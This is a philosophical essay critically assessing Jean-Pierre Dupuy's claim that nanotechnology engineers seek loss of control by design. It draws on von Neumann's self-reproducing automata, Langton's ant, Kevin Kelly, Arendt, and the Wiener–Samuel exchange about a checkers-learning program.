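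Bensaude-Vincent and Guchet take their third kind of machine, the concrete machine, from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. His example is the engineer Guimbal's generator, which is small enough to sit inside a water pipe. In open air, heat would have destroyed so small a generator, so Guimbal put it in a casing full of oil and put the casing in the water. The water drives the turbine and carries off the heat. The oil lubricates the generator, takes the heat to the casing and, because it is under higher pressure, keeps the water out. Such a machine works because of its surroundings, and its inventor couldn't have deduced it from general principles. Bensaude-Vincent and Guchet nevertheless think engineers control it better than they control a conventional machine.

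They examined published designs and found mostly Cartesian machines. Drexler's assemblers were factories shrunk to the size of molecules. Molecular circuits were collections of parts that each had one task. Researchers who used DNA in electronics took a mechanism out of a complex living system and gave it a single function. Chemists who used self-assembly came closer to something new, but most made static structures, and getting the molecules to form the right ones took great ingenuity.

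The most telling case is the "molecular wheelbarrow" made by the French researcher Christian Joachim and his group. Its designers define a molecular machine as a molecule "responding to the orders of its operator". The wheelbarrow did not move as they had predicted. It bent where it should have stayed rigid, and quantum fluctuations kept it from settling. Their own creation had surprised them, which Dupuy regards as the mark of success, but they had learned only which obstacles were in their way.

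Dupuy can still find support in the same article. Bensaude-Vincent and Guchet call the machine metaphor the "pivot" of the convergence between nanotechnology and biotechnology. Biologists describe ribosomes as assembly lines, myosins as motors, and polymerases (the enzymes that copy DNA) as copying machines. Some admit they don't mean it literally, but the metaphor now guides how they interpret their experiments. Clocks, von Neumann's automata and Guimbal's generator are all machines, so Dupuy can fairly say that researchers in both fields treat life as machinery.

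Dupuy's argument relies on a very broad idea of a machine. Bensaude-Vincent and Guchet complain that the word means less the more things it covers, and a biologist who calls a ribosome an assembly line may have in mind something as predictable as a car plant. Of the three kinds of machine they distinguish, only the complex machine is by nature beyond its designer's control. Dupuy needs von Neumann's ideas to get from the assumption that life is a machine to the claim that engineers want machines they can't master.

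## Von Neumann on machines too complex for their builders to foresee

Those ideas come from a lecture that John von Neumann gave at Caltech on 20 September 1948, eleven years before Feynman's talk. Dupuy and Grinbaum trace the whole NBIC convergence to von Neumann's lecture. Von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped to design early electronic computers, was speaking at a symposium on the brain to an audience that included physiologists, psychologists and psychiatrists. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he compared computers with living organisms, calling both "automata", and hoped to learn something about each. The obvious difference between them was size. He estimated that the human nervous system had about ten billion neurons, while a computer had a few thousand or tens of thousands of elements.

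### What a network of neurons can do

Von Neumann's argument about complexity starts from a result that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had published in 1943. McCulloch, who was in the audience, was a psychiatrist and neurophysiologist, and Pitts was a young logician. They had replaced the real neuron with a much simpler "formal neuron", which is either firing or silent. It has excitatory inputs, perhaps some inhibitory ones, and a threshold of one or two. It fires after a fixed delay if the number of active excitatory inputs is at least the threshold and no inhibitory input is active.

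With two excitatory inputs and a threshold of two, the neuron fires only if both inputs are active, so it computes logical "and". With a threshold of one it computes "or", and an inhibitory input supplies "not". Neurons can also feed their output back into the network, which gives it a memory. Von Neumann described a small learning circuit of this kind in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which includes five lectures he gave at the University of Illinois in December 1949. The circuit counts how often one signal follows another, and after 256 such pairings it responds to the second signal alone.

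McCulloch and Pitts showed that a network of formal neurons can carry out any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. For a simple device, such a description amounts to a list of the input patterns that should produce an output, so an engineer can build a group of neurons to detect each pattern and connect all the groups to the output. Von Neumann thought this settled the old argument about whether some activities of the mind are beyond any machine, because some network can perform any activity that a critic can describe exactly.

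He then asked whether people can always say exactly what they mean. Anyone can describe a triangle as three straight lines that meet in pairs. But people also recognise triangles that have curved sides, have gaps in their sides or consist only of shading, and each addition makes the description longer. Triangles are also a tiny part of what people recognise by what he called "visual analogy". In Illinois von Neumann estimated that about a fifth of the brain, or two billion neurons, does nothing else. Perhaps no description of this ability is shorter than a wiring diagram of the visual brain. In that case the theorem is true but useless, because the builder would already need the network to get the description required to build it.

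Dupuy and Grinbaum take this to mean that McCulloch and Pitts's approach was futile for complex behaviour. Von Neumann offered the idea only as a possibility, and when he supported it in Illinois with a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, he admitted that he was twisting the theorem a little. He gave a rather different account in the discussion after the Caltech lecture, when the physiologist Ralph Gerard asked whether there was a catch. He answered that within 10 or 20 years people might well describe everything the nervous system outwardly does, but that a network designed from that description might be too large to fit into the physical universe. In the lecture, he had suspected instead that the description would be the longer of the two. Both accounts imply that knowing what a brain does is not enough to build one of the same size.

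Dupuy and Grinbaum illustrate the conjecture with a remark from *The Economist* in 2003 that engineers will not know how to make nanomachines until they start building them. But the remark is about a different problem, since engineers who don't yet know how a material behaves can find out by trying, and may then be able to summarize what they learned in a few lines.

### A machine that copies itself

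Von Neumann's second puzzle was why reproduction doesn't reduce complexity with each generation. Animals have offspring as complex as themselves, and evolution has produced organisms far more complex than their ancestors. Yet a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and it seems that any machine should be more complicated than what it builds, because it must contain a full description of the product, plus the equipment to read that description and do the building.

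To show that machines could do the same, von Neumann imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of simple part float in large numbers. A constructor, A, reads a coded description of any machine and builds that machine from the floating parts. A copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it. A controller, C, has A build the machine and then has B copy the description. C then puts the copy into the new machine and releases the machine.

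He called these three devices together D, then supposed that somebody writes a description of D and inserts it into D. The resulting machine builds another D, copies the description and puts the copy inside the new D, so the offspring is exactly like the parent.

The automaton uses the description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as an object to copy. If the description had to describe itself, it would need to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. In von Neumann's scheme it describes only A, B and C, and the copier copies the description itself.

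The same arrangement allows offspring to differ from their parents. Suppose the description specifies D plus another device, F, so that the automaton makes an F each time it reproduces. If somebody alters the part about F, the automaton will make something else instead, but it will still reproduce, and its descendants will inherit the change because B copies whatever the description contains. Altering the part about D will usually produce a machine that can't reproduce. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene and the alterations to mutations, five years before Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA. But he added that a real gene, unlike the automaton's description, probably contains only "general pointers, general cues". He thought this difference was very important, and he was more careful about the genome than many of the people who later called it a program.

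From this he conjectured that there is a threshold in the number of parts. Below it, an automaton can make only things simpler than itself, because it has no room for a constructor, a copier and a controller. Above it, automata can make others as complex as themselves or more so, and the process can become "explosive". In Illinois von Neumann guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, though he had no good estimate. By complexity, which he called "complication", he meant roughly the difficulty of what an object can do, and he said the whole idea would remain vague until somebody defined it properly.

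Dupuy and Grinbaum add that von Neumann supposed this threshold was also the point at which an object becomes simpler than a description of its properties. He did say in Illinois that the two ideas were in harmony, but his own automaton suggests that the two thresholds are separate. It must be above the first, since it copies itself without loss, yet before anyone had built one, he could explain in a page or two what it would do.

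### The helpless builder

According to Dupuy and Grinbaum, von Neumann prophesied that the builder of automata would soon be as helpless before his creation as people are before complex natural phenomena. Dupuy repeats the sentence in *The Ethics of Technology before the Apocalypse* (2005). Both texts cite Dupuy's own history of cybernetics rather than anything by von Neumann. The prophecy does not appear in the parts of the lecture where one would expect it, on description, errors and self-reproduction, or in the discussion that followed. Unless it turns up elsewhere in von Neumann's work, it is best to treat it as Dupuy's gloss.

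Most of what von Neumann said about builders suggests the opposite. He thought engineers were unlikely to build much more complex automata without first having "a very advanced and subtle theory" of them. Dupuy regards him as the founder of the bottom-up approach, in which engineers build things before they understand them, but here von Neumann expected the understanding to come first. He did say that designers were more in the dark than nature was. They made computers stop at the first error because they could find one faulty part by repeatedly dividing the machine in two, but often couldn't find several. He called this "overcaution, generated by ignorance", and wanted a theory that would end that ignorance.

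McCulloch drew the contrast more sharply when he said he envied von Neumann, who had a blueprint of every machine he dealt with, whereas a psychiatrist faces "an alien, or enemy's, machine" and doesn't know exactly what it is supposed to do. This is very close to the helplessness Dupuy describes, but McCulloch saw it in people who study brains and thought people who build machines were free of it. In Illinois, von Neumann even chose to work with artificial automata since "we know [them] completely because we made them", much as Vico would have recommended.

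One remark in the Illinois lectures does support Dupuy. Living things survive many errors, and von Neumann thought that a machine could do so only if its parts had considerable autonomy and could reorganise themselves. But when several parts can each take control in an emergency, they may start to work against one another. He had seen signs of this only in the human nervous system, but it suggests that engineers may have to give up some control over a machine to make it robust.

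### Wiener against von Neumann

Dupuy presents Norbert Wiener as von Neumann's opposite. In the Metanexus essay he notes that Wiener took the word "cybernetics" from the Greek for a steersman, and he associates Wiener with Descartes' project of mastering the world. In *Jean-Pierre Dupuy, Aux origines des sciences cognitives*, a review of Dupuy's history, Havelange (1995) explains what the contrast means for a network of neurons. The first cyberneticians saw a network as a device that turns inputs into outputs to perform a task set in advance, much as a thermostat does. Their successors, in what Dupuy calls the second cybernetics, saw it as an autonomous system whose own behaviour is worth studying, as one might study a traffic jam, which has no task to perform.

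The contrast fits the two periods better than the two men. In his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener argued that machines can make other machines in their own image, and much of von Neumann's lecture and the discussion after it was about keeping machines under control. Von Neumann imagined a computer that makes one error in every ten billion operations. On a problem that takes a trillion operations, it would make about 100 errors, so its answer would be worthless. He then imagined connecting three of these computers, having them compare results after every operation, and letting the majority decide. The answer would then be wrong only if two of them failed on the same operation, and the chance of this happening anywhere in the problem is about one in 33 million.

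The psychologist Ward Halstead asked von Neumann whether noise, or random disturbance, was good or bad in his machines, and presumed it was bad if he wanted rational results. In the second cybernetics, noise could be good. Havelange includes Heinz von Foerster's principle of "order from noise" (1960) and the biophysicist Henri Atlan's "complexity from noise" (1979) among its ideas. These ideas fit Dupuy's account of self-organization better than von Neumann's lecture does.

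Von Neumann's three computers also protect only against faulty parts that fail independently. If all three work perfectly but their design leads to something nobody foresaw, their results will still match every time. Dupuy is concerned with this kind of surprise, which even a very small program can produce.

### Langton's ant

Christopher Langton, an American computer scientist, devised this program in the 1980s. An "ant" starts on an endless grid of white squares. At each step, it turns right if its square is white or left if its square is black, switches the square to the other color, and moves forward one square.

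Suppose the ant starts facing north. On each of the first four steps it finds a white square and turns right, so it walks round a block of four squares, leaves them all black and returns to where it began. Because that square is now black, on the fifth step the ant turns left, changes the square back to white and leaves the block to the west. For the next few hundred steps it makes small patterns, some of them symmetrical. Then it wanders in a growing patch of black and white squares with no apparent order.

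After about 10,000 steps the ant stops wandering and begins a cycle of 104 steps that moves it two squares horizontally and two vertically. It repeats this cycle forever, building a diagonal road across the empty grid. Nobody wrote the road into the program or has found a way to deduce it from the two rules, except by following the ant until the road appears. People have also started the ant on grids with a finite number of black squares. It has built a road in every case that anyone has followed for long enough, but nobody has proved that it always will.

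Yet mathematicians can prove some things about the ant without running the program, such as that it can't stay within a fixed area for ever. Suppose it did. The rules also work unambiguously backwards, so an ant confined to a limited number of squares would have to repeat its whole history, returning to each square it visits again and again. Take the highest row it ever reaches and, in that row, the visited square furthest to the right. Because the ant turns at every step, it alternates between sideways and vertical moves, and so it always enters a given square sideways or always enters it vertically. If it enters this square sideways, it must come from the left and leave downwards, which is a right turn. That turns the square black, so on its next visit the ant will turn left and leave through the top, which contradicts this being the highest row. If it enters from below, it must leave to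 the left, and by the same reasoning it will leave to the right next time, which contradicts this being the furthest square to the right.

### Prediction and control

Dupuy's argument can conflate three problems. A system may have no short description, people may be unable to predict it without running it, or they may be unable to control it. Langton's ant has a description a few lines long, so a system can be unpredictable without the kind of complexity that von Neumann saw in the visual brain. The programmer also has complete control of the ant and can stop it, start it again or put a black square in its path. A computer can run the first 10,000 steps in a fraction of a second, so after one run people know that the road will appear.

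In Illinois von Neumann reminded his audience of Alan Turing's proof that no automaton can predict the behaviour of every other automaton. The proof rules out a single method that works for all machines, but some machines are still predictable. For example, a program that counts to ten and then stops will clearly stop. Engineers who need to know what a machine will do can restrict themselves to designs they are able to analyse.

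Control does not require detailed prediction either. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast. The biologist Paul Weiss raised a harder case after the Caltech lecture. He said the nervous system recovers from countless injuries that nobody could have foreseen, and asked how a designer could have built in all the remedies. Von Neumann replied that a designer needs to foresee errors only "generically". If a circuit works as long as every resistor stays within 10 per cent of its design value, it will survive any experiment that keeps the resistors within that limit. An armour plate will stop anything up to a certain force, including shells from a gun invented after the plate was made.

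Past the limit, the plate breaks. A tipping point is a similar limit in a system that has so far been robust. Beyond it, a small additional push changes the system suddenly and often for good. In a shallow lake, for example, water plants hold down the mud and take up nutrients, so the water can stay clear for years while fertiliser runs in from the surrounding farms. This robustness hides how close the lake is to its limit. Eventually enough algae grow to shade the plants, which die. The mud then rises and the lake turns murky, and it may stay murky even after the farmers cut their fertiliser back to the earlier level.

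Dupuy appeals to limits like this when he denies that technology is beyond human choice. He writes that everything happens as if people were the puppets of their own creations only when they cross certain critical thresholds. These thresholds differ from von Neumann's, which was the number of parts a machine needs to make others as complex as itself. Crossing a tipping point can also take away control without producing anything new or more complex. People can sometimes keep control even when they can't predict much. For example, somebody who knew roughly how much fertiliser the lake could take could keep it clear without knowing where any single alga would drift.

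Von Neumann's self-copying automaton, once it starts to mutate, comes closest to the example Dupuy needs. Its builder can describe the first machine completely and still be unable to list its descendants, because copying errors will make them differ and their surroundings will determine which ones survive. The builder can still control surprising descendants by emptying the reservoir, but loses control if the machines get out and find parts elsewhere. Whether they can depends on what they are made of and how well the reservoir is sealed. An engineer who wants to be surprised, as Dupuy says the engineers of the future will, can still keep the machines contained.

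## The claim that engineers seek loss of control

In several texts from 2004 to 2008, Dupuy explains, often in the same words, why engineers would want to make things they will not master. He never sets out the reasoning in numbered steps, but it is roughly as follows.

1. The nanotechnology programme, and the NBIC convergence above all, aims to make living or self-organizing systems.
2. The essential property of such systems is that they produce things that are radically new.
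3. Anyone who wants to make a thing wants it to have its essential properties.
4. Nobody can foresee what is radically new, and its maker is no exception.
5. People do not master what they cannot foresee.

So these engineers want to make something they will not master. A convenient name for this conclusion is non-mastery by design.

Dupuy words the crucial steps differently in different places. Dupuy and Roure write that whoever wants to manufacture life necessarily wants to reproduce its essential capacity, which is to create something radically new in its turn. In "Complexity and Uncertainty", his paper for the European Commission's expert group, Dupuy makes the milder claim that someone who wants to fabricate life must be able to simulate "one of its most essential properties", the capacity to become ever more complex. But complexity and novelty are different. A tax code becomes more complex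 every year, mostly in ways its drafters intended. Only the wording about novelty implies that the makers can't foresee what they will get.

Dupuy said in a lecture at Innsbruck in November 2005 that few nanobiotechnologists are honest or bold enough to admit that they aim to make life. He named a research centre and a company in Venice as exceptions, but had "no doubt" that the same aim drove the others, whether or not they hid it. This premise is hard to test because he counts both admissions and silence in its favour. Laurent and Petit (2005), in *Nanosciences and its Convergence with other Technologies*, found it hard to imagine how the projects of the time could lead to a "parallel biology", because they thought those projects incomparably simpler than any organism. This doesn't show that engineers lack the aim, since people can aim at something they can't achieve.

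### The sorcerer's apprentice

In Goethe's 1797 poem, the apprentice forgets the word that stops the broom. He splits it with an axe, but both halves keep fetching water until the master comes home. The apprentice was only trying to fill a tub, and he caused a flood because he overestimated his skill.

In Dupuy's updated story of the sorcerer's apprentice, people lose control "by design", and the apprentice would be disappointed with a broom that only fetched water. In the Metanexus essay, he adds that design will from now on mean "not mastery, but non-mastery and out-of-controlness".

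Losing control "by design" can mean two things. People can lose control because of how something is designed, as the owner of a badly designed boat does, or they can lose it on purpose. Critics of technology have always made the first claim, but Dupuy means that engineers lose control on purpose. That claim depends on his whole argument that they want to create life.

Dupuy's claim also differs from a charge of carelessness. Nobody wants or expects an accident. A reckless driver who speeds on an icy road knows that something may go wrong, but he would still welcome more grip. Non-mastery by design is more like the coin toss before a football match. The referee wants a result he can't control, and if he learned to make the coin land on heads every time, he would have to find another way to choose ends. A person can therefore coherently want not to control something. But the referee still controls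 the conditions of the toss. He decides when to throw the coin, and the result affects only which way the teams play.

Dupuy himself sometimes blurs the line between design and recklessness. He writes that it will be "an inevitable temptation, not to say a task or a duty", for nanotechnologists to start processes they cannot control. Only "task" and "duty" fit "by design", because people set out to do them, while giving in to temptation is reckless. He also justifies the sentence differently in two versions. In the paper for the European Commission he writes "as explained before", referring to the argument about wanting life. The version by Dupuy and Grinbaum has "as predicted by von Neumann" instead, which relies on the doubtful prophecy about the helpless builder.

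### Arendt on acting into nature

Much of the background comes from *The Human Condition* (1958) by Hannah Arendt, a German-born American philosopher. Dupuy quotes the same long passage from it in successive versions of his argument. Arendt distinguishes making from acting. A carpenter who makes a table has a plan, knows when the table is finished, and can destroy it if he doesn't like it. Someone who acts, for instance by founding a party or insulting a neighbour, sets off a series of responses by other people that he can neither predict nor undo. Arendt thought people had long found this uncertainty hard to bear and had tried to manage human affairs as a kind of making.

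In Arendt's account, this attempt unexpectedly led people to act on nature as they had previously acted on one another. Scientists at first only observed nature. Then they set up conditions that provoked natural processes, and eventually they learned to start processes that would never have happened on earth without them. Arendt calls this acting "into nature", and warns that some of these may be processes "of no return". She illustrates the attitude with the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun's remark in December 1957 that basic research is what he is doing when he doesn't know what he is doing.

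Dupuy says that this analysis fits the NBIC convergence perfectly, and draws from it the paradox that as people's power grows, their control over the consequences of their actions shrinks. But the people Arendt describes spread uncertainty while trying to get rid of it, and none of them wants less control. Dupuy adds the intention to lose control, which nothing in the passage he quotes supports. Von Braun's remark comes closest, but it is a joke about how ignorant researchers are when they start, and someone who doesn't know what he is doing may be keen to find out.

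Arendt is more useful to Dupuy for explaining why people should worry about losing control. She thought that people could remedy the effects of their actions on one another by forgiving what can't be undone and by making promises that give the future a little certainty. Neither remedy is available to scientists who start an irreversible process in nature, because nature doesn't forgive or make promises. This reason for caution doesn't depend on Drexler's replicators or on whether anyone intended the process, since a chain reaction is just as hard to stop if the people who started it had no wish to be surprised.

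### Technology as a force of its own

Other critics have held that technology develops by itself and that engineers merely serve it. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in 1954 that modern societies look for the most efficient method in every field, from farming to propaganda, and that once somebody has found it, nobody is really free to use another. The engineer then records the result of a calculation more than he chooses. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, was more cautious in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He described societies that drift through one change after another without choosing the overall direction, and people who adjust their goals to suit the machines they already have. He read *Frankenstein* as the story of a man who makes something powerful and then abandons it.

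For Dupuy, what engineers want matters more than anything else, so he has good reason to reject technological determinism, the view that technology sets its own course and society follows, whatever engineers want. He said at Innsbruck, "I do not advocate any form of technological determinism", and added that people will always be free to set limits for themselves. Dupuy and Grinbaum call it a gross simplification to treat technology as if it developed only by its own internal logic. They point out that bans and moratoria have a major effect on research, and that ethics committees would otherwise have no purpose.

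Yet in the same Innsbruck lecture Dupuy speaks of technology's autonomy from the intentions of the people who devise, make and use it. He thinks almost any leader in Truman's place would have dropped the atomic bomb, because possessing it meant using it. He also says that if von Neumann is right, there will "necessarily" be a social context in which the decision to make life from scratch succeeds.

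The claim that engineers lose control of a technology by design is hard to reconcile with the claim that technology is independent of its makers' intentions. If it is independent, it makes no difference whether they intend to master it. The best way to reconcile the two is to say that people choose whether to start but no longer have a say after some threshold. This reading fits the bomb if the threshold was building it, but it doesn't fit the remark about making life, because Dupuy was already calling the outcome necessary in 2005, when nobody had yet made life.

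### Kevin Kelly's sentence

The 2008 version of the argument relies heavily on one quotation to show that engineers have this aim. In the Metanexus essay, Dupuy quotes Kevin Kelly as saying that "the power of a technology is proportional to its inherent out-of-controlness" and to its ability to surprise. Kelly adds that a technology that cannot make people worry is not revolutionary enough. Dupuy calls Kelly an "influential visionary" and an "American applied physicist". Immediately after the quotation, Dupuy announces that a new conception of engineering has arrived.

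Kelly is a writer and editor. According to the biography in *Kelly, Kevin*, an interview on the website of the management writer Tom Peters, he published and edited the *Whole Earth Review* from 1984 to 1990, co-founded *Wired* in 1993 and was its executive editor until 1999. Another Kevin Kelly, a physicist, worked on nanotechnology at Rice University, and Dupuy may have confused the two. The mistake matters because Dupuy uses the quotation as an applied physicist's testimony about what people in his own profession want, but Kelly was commenting on a profession he didn't belong to.

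Kelly (2000) began *Spiritual Robots*, a talk at a Stanford symposium that April, by saying that he was "not a scientist or technologist" and was mostly a social observer. The symposium was about whether spiritual robots would replace humanity by 2100, and Kelly discussed the question one word at a time. When he reached "robots", he addressed Bill Joy's fear of self-replicating systems going out of control, and gave an early version of the sentence that Dupuy later quoted.

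Kelly answered Joy by comparing the development of technology to raising children. Following Hans Moravec, he called robots the children of our minds. He said parents train their children for an "inevitable letting-go", and that it would be cruel never to let them go, though every parent of a teenager is slightly worried. He took worry about the new technologies as a sign of their power. He thought people should train a technology to be "a good citizen", then expect to let it go and cope with the times when they can't control it.

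Dupuy leaves out the children and the training. His footnote cites a text with the same title in *The Technium*, a work in progress on Kelly's website, and the wording he quotes includes the phrase about the ability to surprise, which is missing from the talk. In either wording, Kelly claims that power and lack of control increase together, but not that engineers want the lack of control. A driver who wants a faster car, for example, also gets a longer stopping distance without wanting it.

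Kelly's comparison of machines to children, which Dupuy leaves out, is better evidence for Dupuy's claim. Parents want to lose control of their children eventually, and Kelly likewise recommends that people deliberately give up control of machines after training them, though this is still one writer's advice to engineers.

Kelly also said in the talk that "technology has its own agenda", and that it wants to get smaller and faster. The Common Reader's *The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind* reports that he later called all human inventions a single organic system, the technium, with its own agenda. This is close to Ellul's picture, but much more cheerful. If Kelly is right, people lose control because of the nature of technology, regardless of what engineers want.

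### Surprise and specification

Dupuy gives surprise different weight in different texts. In the official report, Dupuy and Roure say that tomorrow's engineer will be at least as much an explorer and experimenter as a builder, and that his successes will be measured "at least as much" by creations that surprise him as by how well his work meets specifications set beforehand. In the paper for the European Commission, Dupuy says that engineers of the future will know they have succeeded when their own creations surprise them, and he doesn't mention specifications. By the time of the Metanexus essay, the engineer is supposed to feel successful "only to the extent that" the component he has made can surprise him.

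The last version is very hard to believe, because it implies that a component that did exactly what the customer ordered would be a failure, and one that did something else would be a success. The French wording is much more plausible, and still interesting, since few people would say that a bridge-builder should be surprised as often as he meets the specification. But it doesn't support the conclusion that engineers seek non-mastery, because an engineer who has to meet a specification as well as surprise himself still needs a good deal of control.

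Dupuy and Roure list some fields that they believe already follow this pattern: artificial life, genetic algorithms, robotics and distributed artificial intelligence, in which many simple programs work together. None of these fields requires handling matter at the nanoscale. Dupuy's examples from nanotechnology itself, in the paper for the European Commission, show researchers seeking more control. In December 2003, IBM made silicon memory chips with a template formed by a polymer whose molecules arrange themselves, and hoped to shrink the storage cells to about a hundredth of their usual size. In the same month, scientists from DuPont, the University of Illinois and MIT used DNA to sort carbon nanotubes by diameter and electronic properties. Both teams used self-assembly to get more regular results. Dupuy introduces these examples by saying that people are "taking more and more control of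 living materials", only a few paragraphs after his line about dispossession by design.

Laurent and Petit's summary of Dupuy's view avoids the difficulty. On their reading, he describes a change of method in which researchers first develop a complex system, then observe it and discover precisely what they didn't expect. He thinks this calls for careful attention because the effects may not fit any probability distribution. They don't mention a wish to lose control. Much of what Dupuy says about risk would still hold on this reading, since a system that nobody understood before building it may be dangerous whatever its builders hoped for. But he would lose the claim that engineers seek loss of control, which separates him from other critics.

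### Wanting life without its surprises

Brewers have worked with a self-organizing system for thousands of years. Yeast grows, reproduces and mutates, and a modern brewer tries to keep the mutations from affecting the beer. He keeps a stock of the strain he likes in a freezer and goes back to it when the yeast in his tanks has changed too much, because his customers want the beer to taste as it did last year. Makers of bacterial insulin do much the same. They want living things to grow and copy themselves, and treat their ability to produce something new as a fault.

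Dupuy can fairly reply that brewers use life but don't try to make it. But somebody who built a cell from scratch could have the brewer's attitude. The builder might want the cell only to make a drug, and be glad if it never evolved. Dupuy could then say that such a cell would not really be alive, or that its maker didn't really want to make life. Either reply would make his premise about wanting true by definition, but it would also make his first premise doubtful, because it would no longer be clear that many engineers want to make life in this sense.

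The claim that novelty is the essential property of life also has problems. A mule is alive, although it is almost always sterile and so leaves no descendants to evolve. Radical novelty comes from populations over many generations, and an engineer who wants to make one organism needn't want everything its descendants might become. Self-organization doesn't always produce novelty either, since traffic jams organize themselves and are much like one another. In the Metanexus essay, Dupuy calls life another word for a self-organizing system, which lets him move from motorway traffic to evolution without giving an argument.

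Even if an engineer wants a system that produces novelty and knows that he won't be able to control it, it doesn't follow that he wants the lack of control. Dupuy's conclusion needs the further assumption that people want everything they know will come with what they want. That assumption is false, at least in this unqualified form, because a patient who has a tooth pulled knows that it will hurt but doesn't want the pain.

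One of Dupuy's own remarks shows why. In the paper for the European Commission, a couple of pages after his line about dispossession by design, he says that the sudden loss of resilience at tipping points gives complex systems a peculiarity that no engineer could build into an artificial system "without being immediately fired from his job". The peculiarity is that "the alarm signals go off only when it is too late". He also quotes the physicist Albert-László Barabási, who says that robustness and vulnerability go together in most complex systems and can't be fully separated.

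Together, these remarks describe an engineer who wants a robust system and gets a hidden weakness with it. He doesn't want the weakness, and would lose his job for including it on purpose. He is in the same position as the patient at the dentist. Dupuy may be thinking of today's engineers, whom the new kind will replace, or he may only mean that employers won't tolerate what some engineers would like to do. But the new kind will have employers too. A company that dismisses people for building in sudden collapse will try to prevent it, so any collapse that still happens will be a mistake.

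### Samuel's checkers program

The remaining step is the inference that people don't master what they can't foresee, which already fails for Langton's ant. A program that learns is a harder test. In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, published an account of a program that learned to play checkers.

The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it found. It measured features of the position, such as how freely the pieces could move, multiplied each by a weight for its importance, and added up the results. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. He had two copies play each other, one of which kept its weights fixed. The other compared its score for the current position with the score it got by looking ahead, and adjusted its weights to bring the first closer to the second. When the learning copy had become the better player, its weights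 were copied to its opponent and play continued. Samuel reported that after eight or ten hours of play, a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it.

Samuel couldn't have foreseen the moves his program would make. If he had been able to predict them all, he could have played them himself and been just as good as the program, so his ignorance of the moves was part of his success. To this extent, he was the kind of engineer Dupuy describes, several decades before Dupuy's critique.

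But he still controlled his program. He could stop it, print out its numbers or go back to earlier ones. It could only move pieces according to the rules of checkers, and its goal was always to win because he had set that goal. Only the way it won surprised him. What Dupuy means by the radically new would include new aims or new kinds of activity, and the program developed neither.

Norbert Wiener found the case more worrying. In *Science* in May 1960, he used Samuel's program as one of his examples to argue that machines can exceed their designers' limits, and can be dangerous for that reason. Samuel replied in the same journal in September that a machine has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down.

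Samuel was right about the will, but this doesn't settle whether he could foresee what the program would do. He put in the features and the rule for adjusting the numbers, but he had to run the program to find out what the final numbers were. In the same way, every theorem in geometry follows from the axioms, yet people needed centuries to find some of them.

Wiener's better argument was that people may find out too late how or when to stop what they have started. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, the spell that stops the broom might have been somewhere in the master's library, but the boy might have drowned before he found the right book. Wiener also imagined an automatic bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner could switch it off at any time, but he could still go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he realised that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

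This limits what we can conclude from the checkers program. Samuel could take as long as he liked over a game, nothing outside the game depended on the result, and he could see at once who had won. If a machine is fast and its effects take months to appear, someone who can't foresee what it will do may well fail to master it, even if they can switch it off. So being unable to foresee what a machine will do doesn't always mean being unable to master it, but it does under some conditions, and Dupuy should have specified them.

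The exchange also fits badly with Dupuy's contrast between Wiener, the champion of control, and von Neumann. Wiener warns that control may fail, while the man whose own program outplayed him insists on it. Neither wanted to lose control, and Wiener advised people to make quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

### What Dupuy can still claim

Dupuy has a good answer to the comparison with the dentist. A patient would accept a painless extraction, which shows that he never wanted the pain. But if an engineer who wants a machine to be the inventor were given a complete list of its future inventions, the machine would have nothing left to invent. Being unable to foresee the results is therefore an inseparable part of what he wants. This isn't true of a brewer, who would be glad to know in advance everything his yeast was going to do.

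This repairs the argument for some engineers, but it shows only that they want to give up foresight. They are like the referee, who wants to be unable to control the coin but does not want to lose control of the match. Such an engineer could have an off switch, a sealed room and the right to throw away any invention he dislikes without losing anything he wanted.

Dupuy could object that the switch and the sealed room offer little protection. To use a switch in time, people have to recognise trouble, which they do by comparing what they see with past failures. Those failures are a poor guide for someone looking for the radically new. If the alarm signals come too late, as Dupuy says they do in complex systems, an engineer with full control of the switch may still press it after the damage is done.

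Kelly's remark about power suggests another objection. Containment protects people from a system partly by limiting what it can do. A microbe that eats spilled oil, for example, is useless in a flask, and its maker will eventually want to release it. Engineers who want powerful systems therefore always have a reason to release them, even if they would prefer to keep control. This is closer to recklessness than to intent, but it explains how a wish to be surprised could lead to a loss of control that nobody wanted.

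Dupuy's last defence is that he is describing a dream that guides research, which ordinary laboratory work may not reflect. This answers the objection based on brewers and nanotube makers. But his evidence then has to come from people who hold that dream, and the two he quotes most prominently, Kelly and Damien Broderick, are both writers. To support his claim, he would need to cite researchers who say they want to make systems that surprise them, and who act accordingly.

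If such people exist, a narrower version of Dupuy's claim is true of them. They intend to make something whose behaviour they can't specify in advance, and they count it as a success when they do. They usually don't intend to give up the power to stop or confine what they make, but the better they succeed, the less they know about when to use that power. Requiring a full forecast of the results before allowing such work would in effect forbid it, but an inspector could still ask how they plan to confine the system and who will watch it.

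## What makers of artificial life have aimed at

Researchers usually say what they are trying to make and what went wrong, so a reader can check Dupuy's claim against laboratory work. A surprise alone proves little, since every laboratory has them. Better evidence is whether the researchers had hoped for the surprise, and whether they kept it or tried to get rid of it.

### A transistor on a strand of DNA

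Dupuy's example is the transistor that physicists at the Technion, in Haifa, built in 2003. A transistor of this type is a switch in which a voltage controls the current between two contacts. A carbon nanotube can serve as the switch, but it is only about a nanometre wide, so it is hard to put in the right place and connect to a wire at each end. Keren, Berman and colleagues (2003) start from this difficulty in *DNA-Templated Carbon Nanotube Field-Effect Transistor*, saying that progress in nanotube electronics requires "precise localization and interconnection".

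Their solution was a long molecule of DNA. A bacterial protein coated one stretch of it, which the team had picked by its sequence. Antibodies stuck to the protein, and a nanotube stuck to the antibodies. The team then plated the rest of the DNA with metal to make the wires, while the protein kept the metal off the stretch with the nanotube. The transistor worked at room temperature. The molecules joined by themselves at each step, but the team had chosen in advance what would join to what.

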